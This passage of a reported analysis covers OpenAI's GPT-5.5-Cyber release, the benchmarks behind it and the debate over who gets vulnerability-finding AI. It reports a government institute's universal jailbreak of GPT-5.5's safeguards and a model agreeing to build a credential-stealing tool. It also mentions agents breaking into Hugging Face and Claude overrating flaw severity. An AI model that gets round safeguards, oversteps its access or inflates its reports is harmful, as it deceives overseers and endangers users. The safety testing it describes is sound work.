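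OpenAI monitors accounts as well as individual requests. If an account's activity passes certain risk thresholds, an automated system reviews it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI can then tighten the filters, suggest that the user apply for Trusted Access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI called this a coarse tool because it will sometimes flag legitimate defenders. Outside advisers to the company argued that much vulnerability research should stay open to ordinary users if they work on their own code, open-source code or a lab system, and produce things like crash reports and patches. They thought some advanced work was too sensitive for general release but important for verified defenders.

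### How the partner programme works

Most companies will never apply for Trusted Access, and many have no security staff to use it. The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program reaches them through firms they already pay. OpenAI's June announcement showed the logos of 28 companies, including Cloudflare, Okta and Sophos.

Suppose the coffee wholesaler pays one of these firms to watch its network. The firm's software flags a strange login and sends the records to GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber. The model works out what the intruder probably did and drafts a rule to detect it next time. The wholesaler gets an alert and the new rule, but its staff have no way to send requests to the model, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

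The security firm decides what the model does for its customers. In its May post, OpenAI suggested using the model to review the firewall rules that block an attack until a patch arrives, connect scattered warning signs, and inspect software updates before a company builds them into its own products.

This arrangement also makes misuse harder to trace, because requests from thousands of customers arrive through one vendor. OpenAI's API has an optional field that identifies the end user behind each request. If a vendor fills it in, OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the rest. In its June announcement, OpenAI said that it and its partners would work together on safeguards and monitoring, but did not specify who must do what.

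### What the three benchmarks measure

OpenAI supported its claim of greater skill with scores on three tests designed by university researchers. Each test uses real vulnerabilities that were already known.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these benchmarks, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. All are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The model gets the unpatched code and a written description of the flaw, often with its rough location and cause. It must then produce an input that triggers the flaw, crashing the unpatched program but not the patched one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

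In 2025, the best result in the paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, so there was little room left for improvement. If OpenAI ran all 1,507 cases, GPT-5.5 failed about 274 and GPT-5.5-Cyber about 217.

ExploitGym tests the step that follows CyberGym. The model starts with an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Of the 898 cases, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). To succeed, the model must retrieve a secret code that it can read only by breaking in, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended vulnerability. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%.

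*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model less help than CyberGym does. It specifies which part of the code to search, the type of vulnerability and the kind of crash to expect, but not where the flaw is. The model has 90 minutes to write a proof of concept. The current set has 344 vulnerabilities: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and 137 in the Linux kernel. The researchers run each attempt on the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions, and an AI judge decides whether the attempt triggered the right flaw. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 63.1%.

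| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Change in successes | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 5% more | 21% fewer |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 52% more | 18% fewer |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 11% more | 18% fewer |

GPT-5.5-Cyber failed roughly a fifth fewer cases than GPT-5.5 on each benchmark. The percentage increase in successes was by far the largest on ExploitGym, at about 50%, because GPT-5.5 had started from a low score there.

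### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI ran the tests itself, and its figures for GPT-5.5 are higher than the researchers'. The difference on SEC-bench Pro is modest. OpenAI reports 63.1%, while Lee and colleagues measured 58.4%. The researchers keep adding vulnerabilities to the benchmark, so OpenAI may have used an earlier set.

On ExploitGym, the researchers counted 120 successes, or 13.4%, about half of OpenAI's 25.95%. They allowed two hours per case, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of cases. They also didn't count as successes 90 cases in which the model captured the secret code through a different vulnerability. Including those would have raised its score to 23.4%. OpenAI's June announcement didn't give its time limit or counting rule, so a longer limit, a looser rule or both could explain the gap.

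The comparison between OpenAI's two models is still useful if OpenAI tested them in the same way. But GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% and the 17.5% that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored in the paper do not show that OpenAI's model was more than twice as good.

In their main test, the researchers switched off common defences, such as placing a program at an unpredictable position in memory, so GPT-5.5-Cyber might not be able to break into four in ten real systems. When they turned the defences on and repeated the 120 cases that GPT-5.5 had solved, it solved 21 of them.

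CyberGym rejects an attempt if the patched program also crashes, even when the attempt triggered the right flaw and the patch was incomplete. Lee and colleagues applied a similar rule to their own benchmark, and it rejected 204 of 464 successful attempts. Some of GPT-5.5-Cyber's failures on CyberGym may therefore be correct answers. All of CyberGym's vulnerabilities were also public by April 2025, so newer models could have been trained on some of them. The CyberGym researchers found no strong sign of this, but they tested only 2025 models.

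The most important limit is that none of the three benchmarks measures patching. CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro use the software developers' existing patch only to check the attack, and ExploitGym hides the patch.

OpenAI's announcement named patching as the bottleneck, but the scores it published were for finding and exploiting flaws, which it said had become quick. That work does help with repair, because an exploit shows which flaws are urgent and a proof of concept gives engineers a way to test the patch. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmarks were only part of the evidence and said it was still evaluating the model on real repairs.

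*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which appeared the same month, is a suitable test. A model must find a vulnerability, prove it exists and write the patch, and the test uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. OpenAI's June announcement did not include a score for it, and separate evidence is needed on how reliable AI-written patches are.

### What OpenAI and government testers found

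OpenAI sorts its models by how much damage they could do. In April it rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity but below "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 had reached that level by having it work for days at a time on browsers and other hardened software. The model found credible memory errors and in some cases gained limited control over the program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor choices about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

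Two government bodies tested GPT-5.5 before its release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model beat earlier GPT models on hacking puzzles and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. But when CAISI's experts worked with it directly, they saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, an older coding model.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was more impressed. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the institute's expert-level tasks when allowed five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, but there were so few tasks that the margins of error overlap. The institute also tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's system card reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Shortly after the card came out, the institute announced a figure of two in ten. Axios' *OpenAI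 makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* also gives two in ten, and three in ten for Claude Mythos Preview.

UK AISI concluded from a simulation that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once inside. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders. GPT-5.5 failed a second simulation, which was based on an industrial control system.

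The institute also tested the safeguards. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it sent the institute had a configuration fault, so the institute could not confirm that the final version worked. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak from its separate tests with outside experts.

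These results are for GPT-5.5, and they apply better to the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber than to the June version. Both government bodies had access to a copy of GPT-5.5 that refused less. That copy was probably close to the May preview, which was about as skilled as GPT-5.5 but refused fewer requests. The June version was better at writing exploits, and GPT-5.5's difficulty with exploits was one of OpenAI's main reasons for rating it below Critical. The April tests therefore can't establish how dangerous the June version was.

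OpenAI's June announcement included no results from CAISI's testing of GPT-5.5-Cyber and no risk rating for the new version. OpenAI does not appear to have issued a separate system card for it.

### Where later models stand

GPT-5.5-Cyber was OpenAI's best security model for only a few weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, and rated it High. Sol beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on an internal test of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them well.

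On 10 August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outside filters. Daybreak Red gives them the specialised models for advanced research and testing exploits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

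On the same set of sensitive requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. One of OpenAI's examples asked for a tool to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies, which can give whoever holds them access to the owner's accounts. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused this request, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it. OpenAI had said in May that it would keep blocking credential theft, so by August the boundary between allowed and blocked requests was at least harder to draw.

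GPT-5.6-Cyber's skills improved less evenly. OpenAI reported that the model beat both GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but OpenAI used a new in-house setup, so the results may not be comparable with June's. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on the standard version of ExploitBench, a harder exploit test. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the test around V8 and divided progress into five levels, the last of which is running any code the attacker chooses, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. A defender who chose the specialised model would therefore be allowed to do more kinds of work with it, but would not always get better results.

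The next generation, GPT-6, brought a larger improvement. The security firm Irregular tests models on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. GPT-5.5 had averaged 26% across 11 scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports averages of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios. Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. By November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also listed a system card for GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model of the same generation.

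## Four views of the release

Most people in this debate accept that AI has made software flaws easier to find, but they disagree about who should get the strongest tools, how soon, and who should check the work. OpenAI's June release was one answer to these questions, and its main rival had given a different one in April.

### OpenAI: repair tools for as many defenders as possible

OpenAI's argument starts from a line in its June announcement: "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." The flaw in the dental clinic's booking component stays open until the clinic deploys a patch, and if flaws are now easy to find, attackers can find this one too. Safety then depends on how quickly the people responsible for the code can repair it, and most of them work outside large technology companies. OpenAI wrote that such capabilities should therefore not be "concentrated in the hands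 of a few".

OpenAI had made the case at greater length in April in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan introduced by Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy. The plan considers the alternative of treating these models as too dangerous for broad use and limiting them to a very small number of approved partners. Anthropic had done roughly that earlier in the month, though the plan doesn't name it. The plan responds that "Attackers will not wait." It argues that criminals can already do real harm with middling models, and that the lead of a few American companies will not last, because techniques spread and freely available models improve. On this reasoning, holding back the best tools slows defenders more than it slows attackers.

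In its plan, OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration", with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities that couldn't run such a model themselves would benefit through security vendors, an idea that became the partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. Baker told CNN on 29 April that OpenAI was opening Trusted Access for Cyber to vetted agencies at every level of government, and that good defence should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50" (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, 2026).

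However, OpenAI has released its most permissive models slowly. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend access to the rest of that tier over the following weeks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). The argument for wide access applies mainly to Codex Security and the middle grade of model.

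This view depends on three assumptions. The first is that attackers will soon get comparable models whatever OpenAI does. The second is that the tools will speed up repair as well as discovery, because otherwise more users will only produce more reports. The third is that identity checks and monitoring will keep out most people who would misuse a permissive model. People who favour a narrower release doubt the third assumption most.

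### Anthropic: the most important software first

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it chose not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Item | Terms in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launch partners | Eleven, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation |
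| Other participants | More than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software |
| Credits for using the model | Up to $100 million |
| Donations to open-source security groups | $4 million |
| Price once the credits end | $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) read, $125 per million written |
| Reporting | A public account of the lessons within 90 days |

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because attackers could use its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. The model had found thousands of serious ones. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic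 said that general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

The case for a short list also depends on timing. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that Glasswing was "really necessary" (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). He expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Every ransomware gang could then find and use flaws cheaply, without leaving traces for the police. If defenders have only six months, it makes sense to focus on the software that most people depend on. A flaw in an operating system endangers hundreds of millions of people, far more than one in the coffee wholesaler's website. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, many of them in power,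 water and healthcare, it estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, called this transition "the most dangerous period", when attackers might gain a significant advantage while the industry adjusts. He wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that he supported Glasswing partly because it would give maintainers the tools for free (Zemlin, 2026).

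Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, but they agree on several points. In a June post published almost three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic also described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. It predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are partners of both companies. But the two companies drew opposite conclusions from the same forecast. OpenAI reasoned that if attackers will soon have such models anyway, every defender left waiting is a loss. Anthropic saw the months before then as valuable because few people had the model, and each new user was one more way for it to reach an attacker. Which conclusion is better depends on how far ahead the restricted model is and how well a company can vet thousands of strangers.

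A short list puts everyone who isn't on it at a disadvantage. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought in April that the coming wave of vulnerabilities might justify a huge investment in getting ahead of it, but he also saw that the plan was bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners". The maintainers of the clinic's booking component would probably be in his position. They could apply through Anthropic's separate scheme for open-source projects, but nobody would have invited them.

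Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's approach. It had always described the restriction as temporary, and in June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In August it offered the security abilities of Mythos 5 through partner companies and set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it divided its scheme for vetting security professionals into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. The scheme is available on every paid Claude plan, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page. Google also offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual limits on security work, Shao reported. All three companies now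 vet defenders for access to less restricted models, so the dispute has narrowed to how strict the vetting should be and how long the strongest models should be limited to a few users.

Some US officials wanted tighter limits than either company did. WIRED reported that the Trump administration imposed its June export controls on Anthropic because it feared that Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate. On this view, a developer's own safeguards are not enough, and the state may step in after a release. But the administration was not consistently strict. In May it had planned an order to get information about AI-discovered flaws to critical institutions before the models became public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the signing was put off at the last minute because the tech industry and Trump himself objected. The order he signed on 2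 June left early government access voluntary.

### Maintainers and engineers: skilled people must finish the job

Dan Guido's firm, Trail of Bits, agrees with OpenAI that finding bugs is now the easy part, and thinks the scarce resource is expert judgement. After the first week of Patch the Planet, the firm listed the work that remains after a tool reports a bug: confirming that it is real, rating its severity correctly, writing a patch that a maintainer will accept, strengthening the surrounding code, and coordinating disclosure. It warned that the volume of AI-generated reports threatens to overwhelm this work.

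Suppose the maintainers of the booking component receive a report that anyone who can edit its settings file can read every patient's record. This is true, but only the clinic's administrator can edit that file, and the administrator is already allowed to read the records. Someone who knows the project can dismiss the report in a few minutes, but fifty such reports a week could take up all of a volunteer's evenings.

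Trail of Bits found that models without explicit guidance rate everything as critical. The best remedy was a threat model and severity criteria specific to the project, which someone who understands the project has to write. Such documents sharply reduced false positives for pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects.

Maintainers who took part in Patch the Planet describe the same problem. One wrote that other AI-generated reports were usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". This maintainer said the programme's own reports were all correct and came with patches that needed only minor changes. Trail of Bits published the comment anonymously on the programme's page, among other praise, so it is a testimonial. It is still useful because the maintainer distinguishes spotting a bug from knowing whether it matters, and describes ordinary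 AI reports as weak at the second.

OpenAI accepts much of this. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told WIRED that maintainers who work for love of open source are now "stuck reviewing slop CVEs", meaning worthless vulnerability reports. OpenAI's June announcement also cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard showing that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. Teams that small can review only a limited number of patches, even if a model can write them quickly.

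Guido told WIRED that he hoped the project would show open-source developers the benefits of AI coding tools as well as the downsides. In a sponsored interview, Risky Bulletin's *Trail of Bits and OpenAI patch the planet* (2026), he said that the work included changing how projects are designed and built. He has a commercial interest in this view, since OpenAI pays his firm for the expert labour he calls scarce.

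Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, was at first sceptical of AI-written patches but later told Zemlin that some were "pretty good". His verdict favours the tools, but it took one of the world's most experienced maintainers to make that judgement.

For an organisation that runs other people's software, much of the work comes after a patch is merged, and writing the patch in ten minutes instead of two days doesn't speed up that work. John Watts, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive in May that organisations must put resources into every stage of repair, including "patch testing, deployment and roll-back", instead of relying on Codex Security alone. Rolling back means returning to the old version when a patch breaks something. If the clinic installs the corrected booking component on Monday and its appointment reminders stop, someone has to notice,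 restore the old version, and decide whether to keep the website open with a known flaw.

This view assumes that human judgement will stay scarce and that models can't soon replace it. That is more likely to hold for some tasks than for others. Trail of Bits already considers duplicate reports easy to remove automatically, and it found that good documentation improves a model's severity ratings. If models also learn to judge what a project's maintainers would accept, experts will have less to do. Responsibility for a live system would be harder to hand to a model, because the clinic suffers if an update fails.

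### The critics: the seller of the remedy helped create the danger

Mint, an Indian business newspaper, made the conflict-of-interest case most fully in its September editorial *Futile to resist?* The editorial argued that OpenAI and Anthropic released models that could find and exploit flaws, then offered subsidised repair tools to the organisations those models had newly exposed. Mint suspected a "create-a-gap-and-fill-it" business model. It argued that the faster the companies release more capable agents, the more damage becomes possible and the more everyone else needs those companies to prevent it. It cited the July break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. Mint accepted that cybercrime is older than AI and that defensive help is welcome, but advised readers to be wary of "shields from those making what they're needed for".

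The criticism could be right even if everyone at OpenAI is acting in good faith. A company that charges by the amount of text its models process earns more from longer scans, and a frightened customer is likely to order more scans. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made a mild version of this point to CIO Dive in May. He said that AI companies need people to buy subscriptions and use tokens, and that Daybreak was "one way to accomplish that", but he still advised companies to try the tools. In *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, Forrester told security chiefs to budget for higher costs, because groups of AI agents use a lot of tokens.

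In Daily Intelligencer's *Worried About AI?* (2026), the columnist John Herrman called OpenAI's May launch "something closer to a sales pitch" than Anthropic's restricted programme. Shao reported that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, and that Gartner forecast organisations would spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly double the previous year's total.

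One critic thinks the companies are responding to an exaggerated threat. People "massively overestimate the impact of AI-augmented attacks", according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a September post by a threat analyst who has studied criminals' systems for more than ten years. He argues that attackers automated their hacking attempts long ago, and that outsiders who have never seen that automation give AI too much credit. Mint takes the opposite view, that AI has made attacks faster and cheaper. Someone could hold either view and still have good reason to distrust a company that profits from fear of attacks.

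In a separate complaint about power, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, and David Lie argued in April that a private company should not decide alone which parts of the world's infrastructure "get defended first". Their essay for The Globe and Mail, which Schneier republished as *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), was about Anthropic but also mentioned OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.4-Cyber. They wrote that when a company misses a flaw in a hospital's software, the people who suffer never had a say. They also thought that no list of 50 companies could replace the specialists who understand medical devices or industrial machinery. They asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but did not call for open release. The Guardian (2026) raised similar questions about private power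 and public risk in an editorial the same month.

Schneier also doubts that the gatekeeping works. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), he suggested that the restricted release helped Anthropic's valuation and concealed a shortage of computing power. He noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. By August he was arguing in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that other models also had the abilities the big laboratories were trying to keep from general users. This makes vetting look less useful as protection, but it also weakens the complaint about power, since a defender whom OpenAI turns away could do much of the same work with someone else's model.

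OpenAI has answered these criticisms in several places, mostly before its critics made them in full. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026), it responded to the charge that it created the danger by saying that digital infrastructure had been vulnerable for years before advanced AI. In an earlier post, *Trusted access for cyber*, it predicted that many providers would soon offer models with strong cyber skills, so its own restraint would not remove the threat. This is a fair reply to the claim that OpenAI put the flaws there, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI made them easier to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, conceded in August that the company had underestimated its models' cyber abilities, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI spiega come difendersi dagli agenti AI*.

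In its April post, OpenAI said that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria for access, such as identity checks, and planned to automate them over time. Baker told Gold that the company should not be the only one to determine who gets its tools, and that it would take guidance from the White House. Published criteria would make arbitrary refusals less likely, but OpenAI still writes and applies them and can withdraw access. Neither the post nor Baker offered the independent audits that Schneier and Lie wanted.

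OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security, and a further $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. OpenAI says local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register for the subsidised access. The subsidy addresses Mint's worry that small organisations would be shut out, at least for those six months. It does less about Mint's other worry, that customers who build their defences around one supplier will find it expensive to leave. It also doesn't settle Mint's question of whether AI companies should bear some liability when their agents identify flaws that attackers exploit before anyone can patch them.

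The critics base their case on the premises that the AI companies have made the danger noticeably worse and that the companies' commercial interests affect whom they trust and what they publish. Neither premise implies that the tools are bad, and a clinic that shares these concerns could still be safer after running Codex Security.

### Where the views part

In late August, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which urged a worldwide effort to strengthen cyber defences. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Trail of Bits and Hugging Face. Mint reported that they asked AI laboratories to give defenders more access to advanced tools, funding and training. So holders of three of the four views have endorsed wider access in principle.

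They still disagree on three questions: whether AI created the problem and patching is now the slowest step, whether people can trust patches written by AI, and whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers. No side has published a full set of predictions, but each side's premises imply the following.

| View | Did AI create the problem, and is patching the slowest step? | Can people trust AI-written patches? | Does wider access favour defenders? |
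|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The flaws are old and AI exposes them. Backlogs will shrink once tools write and test patches. | Yes, after automatic tests and human review. Maintainers will accept most of them. | Yes. Repairs will speed up more than attacks, and vetting will stop most misuse. |
| Narrow release | AI makes old flaws much cheaper to exploit. Patching is slowest, so widely shared software should come first. | Often enough for expert partners to use them at scale. | Only after a head start and with better safeguards. Opening up too early will bring more attacks. |
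| Maintainers and engineers | AI has multiplied the reports. The slowest steps are checking, review and deployment, more than writing the patch. | Only if someone who knows the project checks them. Unchecked patches will break things or miss the real flaw. | Yes, where skilled people come with the tools. Elsewhere, maintainers will mostly get more noise. |
| Critics | AI companies made the danger worse, or exaggerate it to sell a remedy. | Not on the seller's word. Independent audits will find more errors than the companies report. | Mainly for those who can pay and pass the vetting. Attackers will use other models. |

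## Did AI create the problem, and is patching now the slowest step?

OpenAI wrote on 22 June that "AI has changed the physics of cybersecurity." Benzinga, a financial news site, ran a headline saying OpenAI had said that AI "broke" cybersecurity. "Broke" implies that cybersecurity worked before and that the companies that build the models are responsible for the damage, while OpenAI's wording allows for the possibility that software was just as faulty all along.

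Both phrases conflate four claims about how AI causes the problem: it exposes old flaws, floods maintainers with poor reports, helps attackers exploit flaws sooner, and introduces flaws into new code. There is strong evidence that AI exposes old flaws, but little that it introduces new ones.

### Old flaws that AI exposed

When OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, it listed flaws that its researchers and partners had found using its models. OpenNET's *OpenAI запустила инициативу Patch the Planet для поиска и исправления уязвимостей* lists those in network software.

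| Software | What Daybreak's researchers found by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Hundreds of issues, with 24 working exploits that give an ordinary user more control of the machine and 8 demonstrations that leak memory addresses |
| OpenBSD | A 23-year-old flaw that lets an ordinary user become administrator |
| FreeBSD | 34 confirmed vulnerabilities, 7 of them with a demonstration of how a user gains more control |
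| Chrome | 5 exploitable flaws in its JavaScript engine, V8 |
| Safari | More than 10 exploitable flaws in about a week |
| Firefox | A flaw that GPT-5.5 found during OpenAI's own safety tests |
| dnsmasq (looks up internet addresses) | 4 vulnerabilities |
| NGINX, Apache, IIS and Pingora (web servers) | A shared weakness called HTTP/2 Bomb |

The OpenBSD flaw is the clearest case of AI exposing an old mistake. The code that lets programs take turns with a shared resource kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. The mistake dates from about 2003, before AI could have made it.

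Developers had only just introduced three of the five Chrome flaws, however, and they fixed those three within days. The same kind of search can therefore catch new mistakes as well as old ones.

Vulnerability discovery has kept its pace since June. Fernholz writes in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that in early November OpenAI reported 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel and 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. He also interviewed Max Justicz, a startup's technology chief who hunts bugs as a hobby. Justicz had once found a flaw in a piece of Debian's code, so he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look for bugs as bad or worse in the same code. Two hours later he had one that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He estimated he had spent about $5,000 on AI to find several exploits.

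Epoch AI, a research group, found that the number of severe vulnerabilities published by 21 established software makers and projects spiked in 2026. It chose these 21 to exclude noisy reports from less reliable sources. Its count omits flaws that have been found but not yet disclosed, so the true rise in discoveries is probably larger.

AI did not create most of these flaws, but they become riskier once a hobbyist with a chatbot can find them in an afternoon. The added risk depends on whether attackers already knew about them. Mozilla patched the Firefox flaw two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that rewards hackers for breaking into popular products. Five of the six Firefox entries were then withdrawn, which OpenAI attributed to the patch. If OpenAI is right, several teams had already found the flaw, and the AI's discovery made Firefox's users safer.

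### Poor reports in large numbers

AI has certainly given maintainers more reports to read. In March 2026 HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which covered open-source software, because it said AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than maintainers could handle them, The Hacker News reported. That pace would be a problem even if every report were correct.

Many are not. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the code changes people send them are low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there worried more about burnout than about the code. These estimates are impressions rather than counts, and they group careful AI-written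 changes with careless human ones. They also cover proposed code, not vulnerability reports.

The best evidence on the quality of vulnerability reports comes from cURL, the data-transfer tool, and it shows improvement. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads cURL's development, complained that worthless AI reports were swamping his team. The following April he wrote that these had dried up, and that good reports, nearly all of them prepared with AI's help, were arriving in growing numbers.

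The good reports exhausted the team too. In June curl (2026) announced that it would not accept vulnerability reports in July, by web form or by email. The maintainers needed rest after months of exceptional work, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. They reopened the form on 3 August. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), curl described the month as "fine" and called the break possibly its best decision in a long while. The pause doesn't prove that the flaws could safely wait, because a month is short and an attacker who found one would not have told the project.

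A report of a real flaw can still mislead a maintainer about its urgency. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that Anthropic reported. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A volunteer who trusted Claude's ratings would often drop other work for a flaw that could have waited.

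Newer models can do better when given strict rules. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes a search for flaws in zlib, a compression library. GPT-5.5-Cyber made the library crash but did not report it, because it determined that real programs would almost never create the conditions for that crash. Weaker models tend to report such crashes as vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits credited the result partly to a strict definition of a reportable finding, but someone who files reports in bulk has little reason to write such a definition.

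### Faster exploitation

A patch shows attackers where to look. Once the maintainers of the clinic's booking component publish their three new lines, anyone who compares the old code with the new can see that the ownership check was missing. Turning that information into an exploit used to take skill and time. The Hacker News reported that the security researcher Himanshu Anand wrote in May that AI could do it in 30 minutes.

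This would undermine the long-standing custom of delaying publication of a vulnerability to give users time to update. As Anthropic describes it, finders publish 90 days after discovering a vulnerability, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. Anand argued that a 90-day wait protects nobody when ten unrelated researchers can find the same bug in six weeks. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy thinks attackers may not even need the patch, because AI agents can build exploits from other public clues about a flaw. He argues that this makes secrecy before the patch less useful.

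Anand's half hour is an estimate of what AI can do and is unlikely to be typical. In ExploitGym's tests, GPT-5.5 exploited only 13.4% of the flaws within two hours. Models have improved since, but many flaws remain hard to exploit even for someone who knows exactly where they are.

Evidence of what attackers actually do is weaker. According to the blog Build Fast with AI, Google's Threat Intelligence Group confirmed on 11 May that attackers had used AI to build an exploit for a flaw with no patch, the first recorded case. One case doesn't show how common such attacks are. Fernholz found no known attack using Justicz's Ubuntu flaw, and the threat analyst behind MalwareTech thinks people greatly overestimate AI's effect on attacks. AI can speed up exploitation, but showing that it has already done so on a large scale would require figures on real attacks.

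### New flaws in AI-written code

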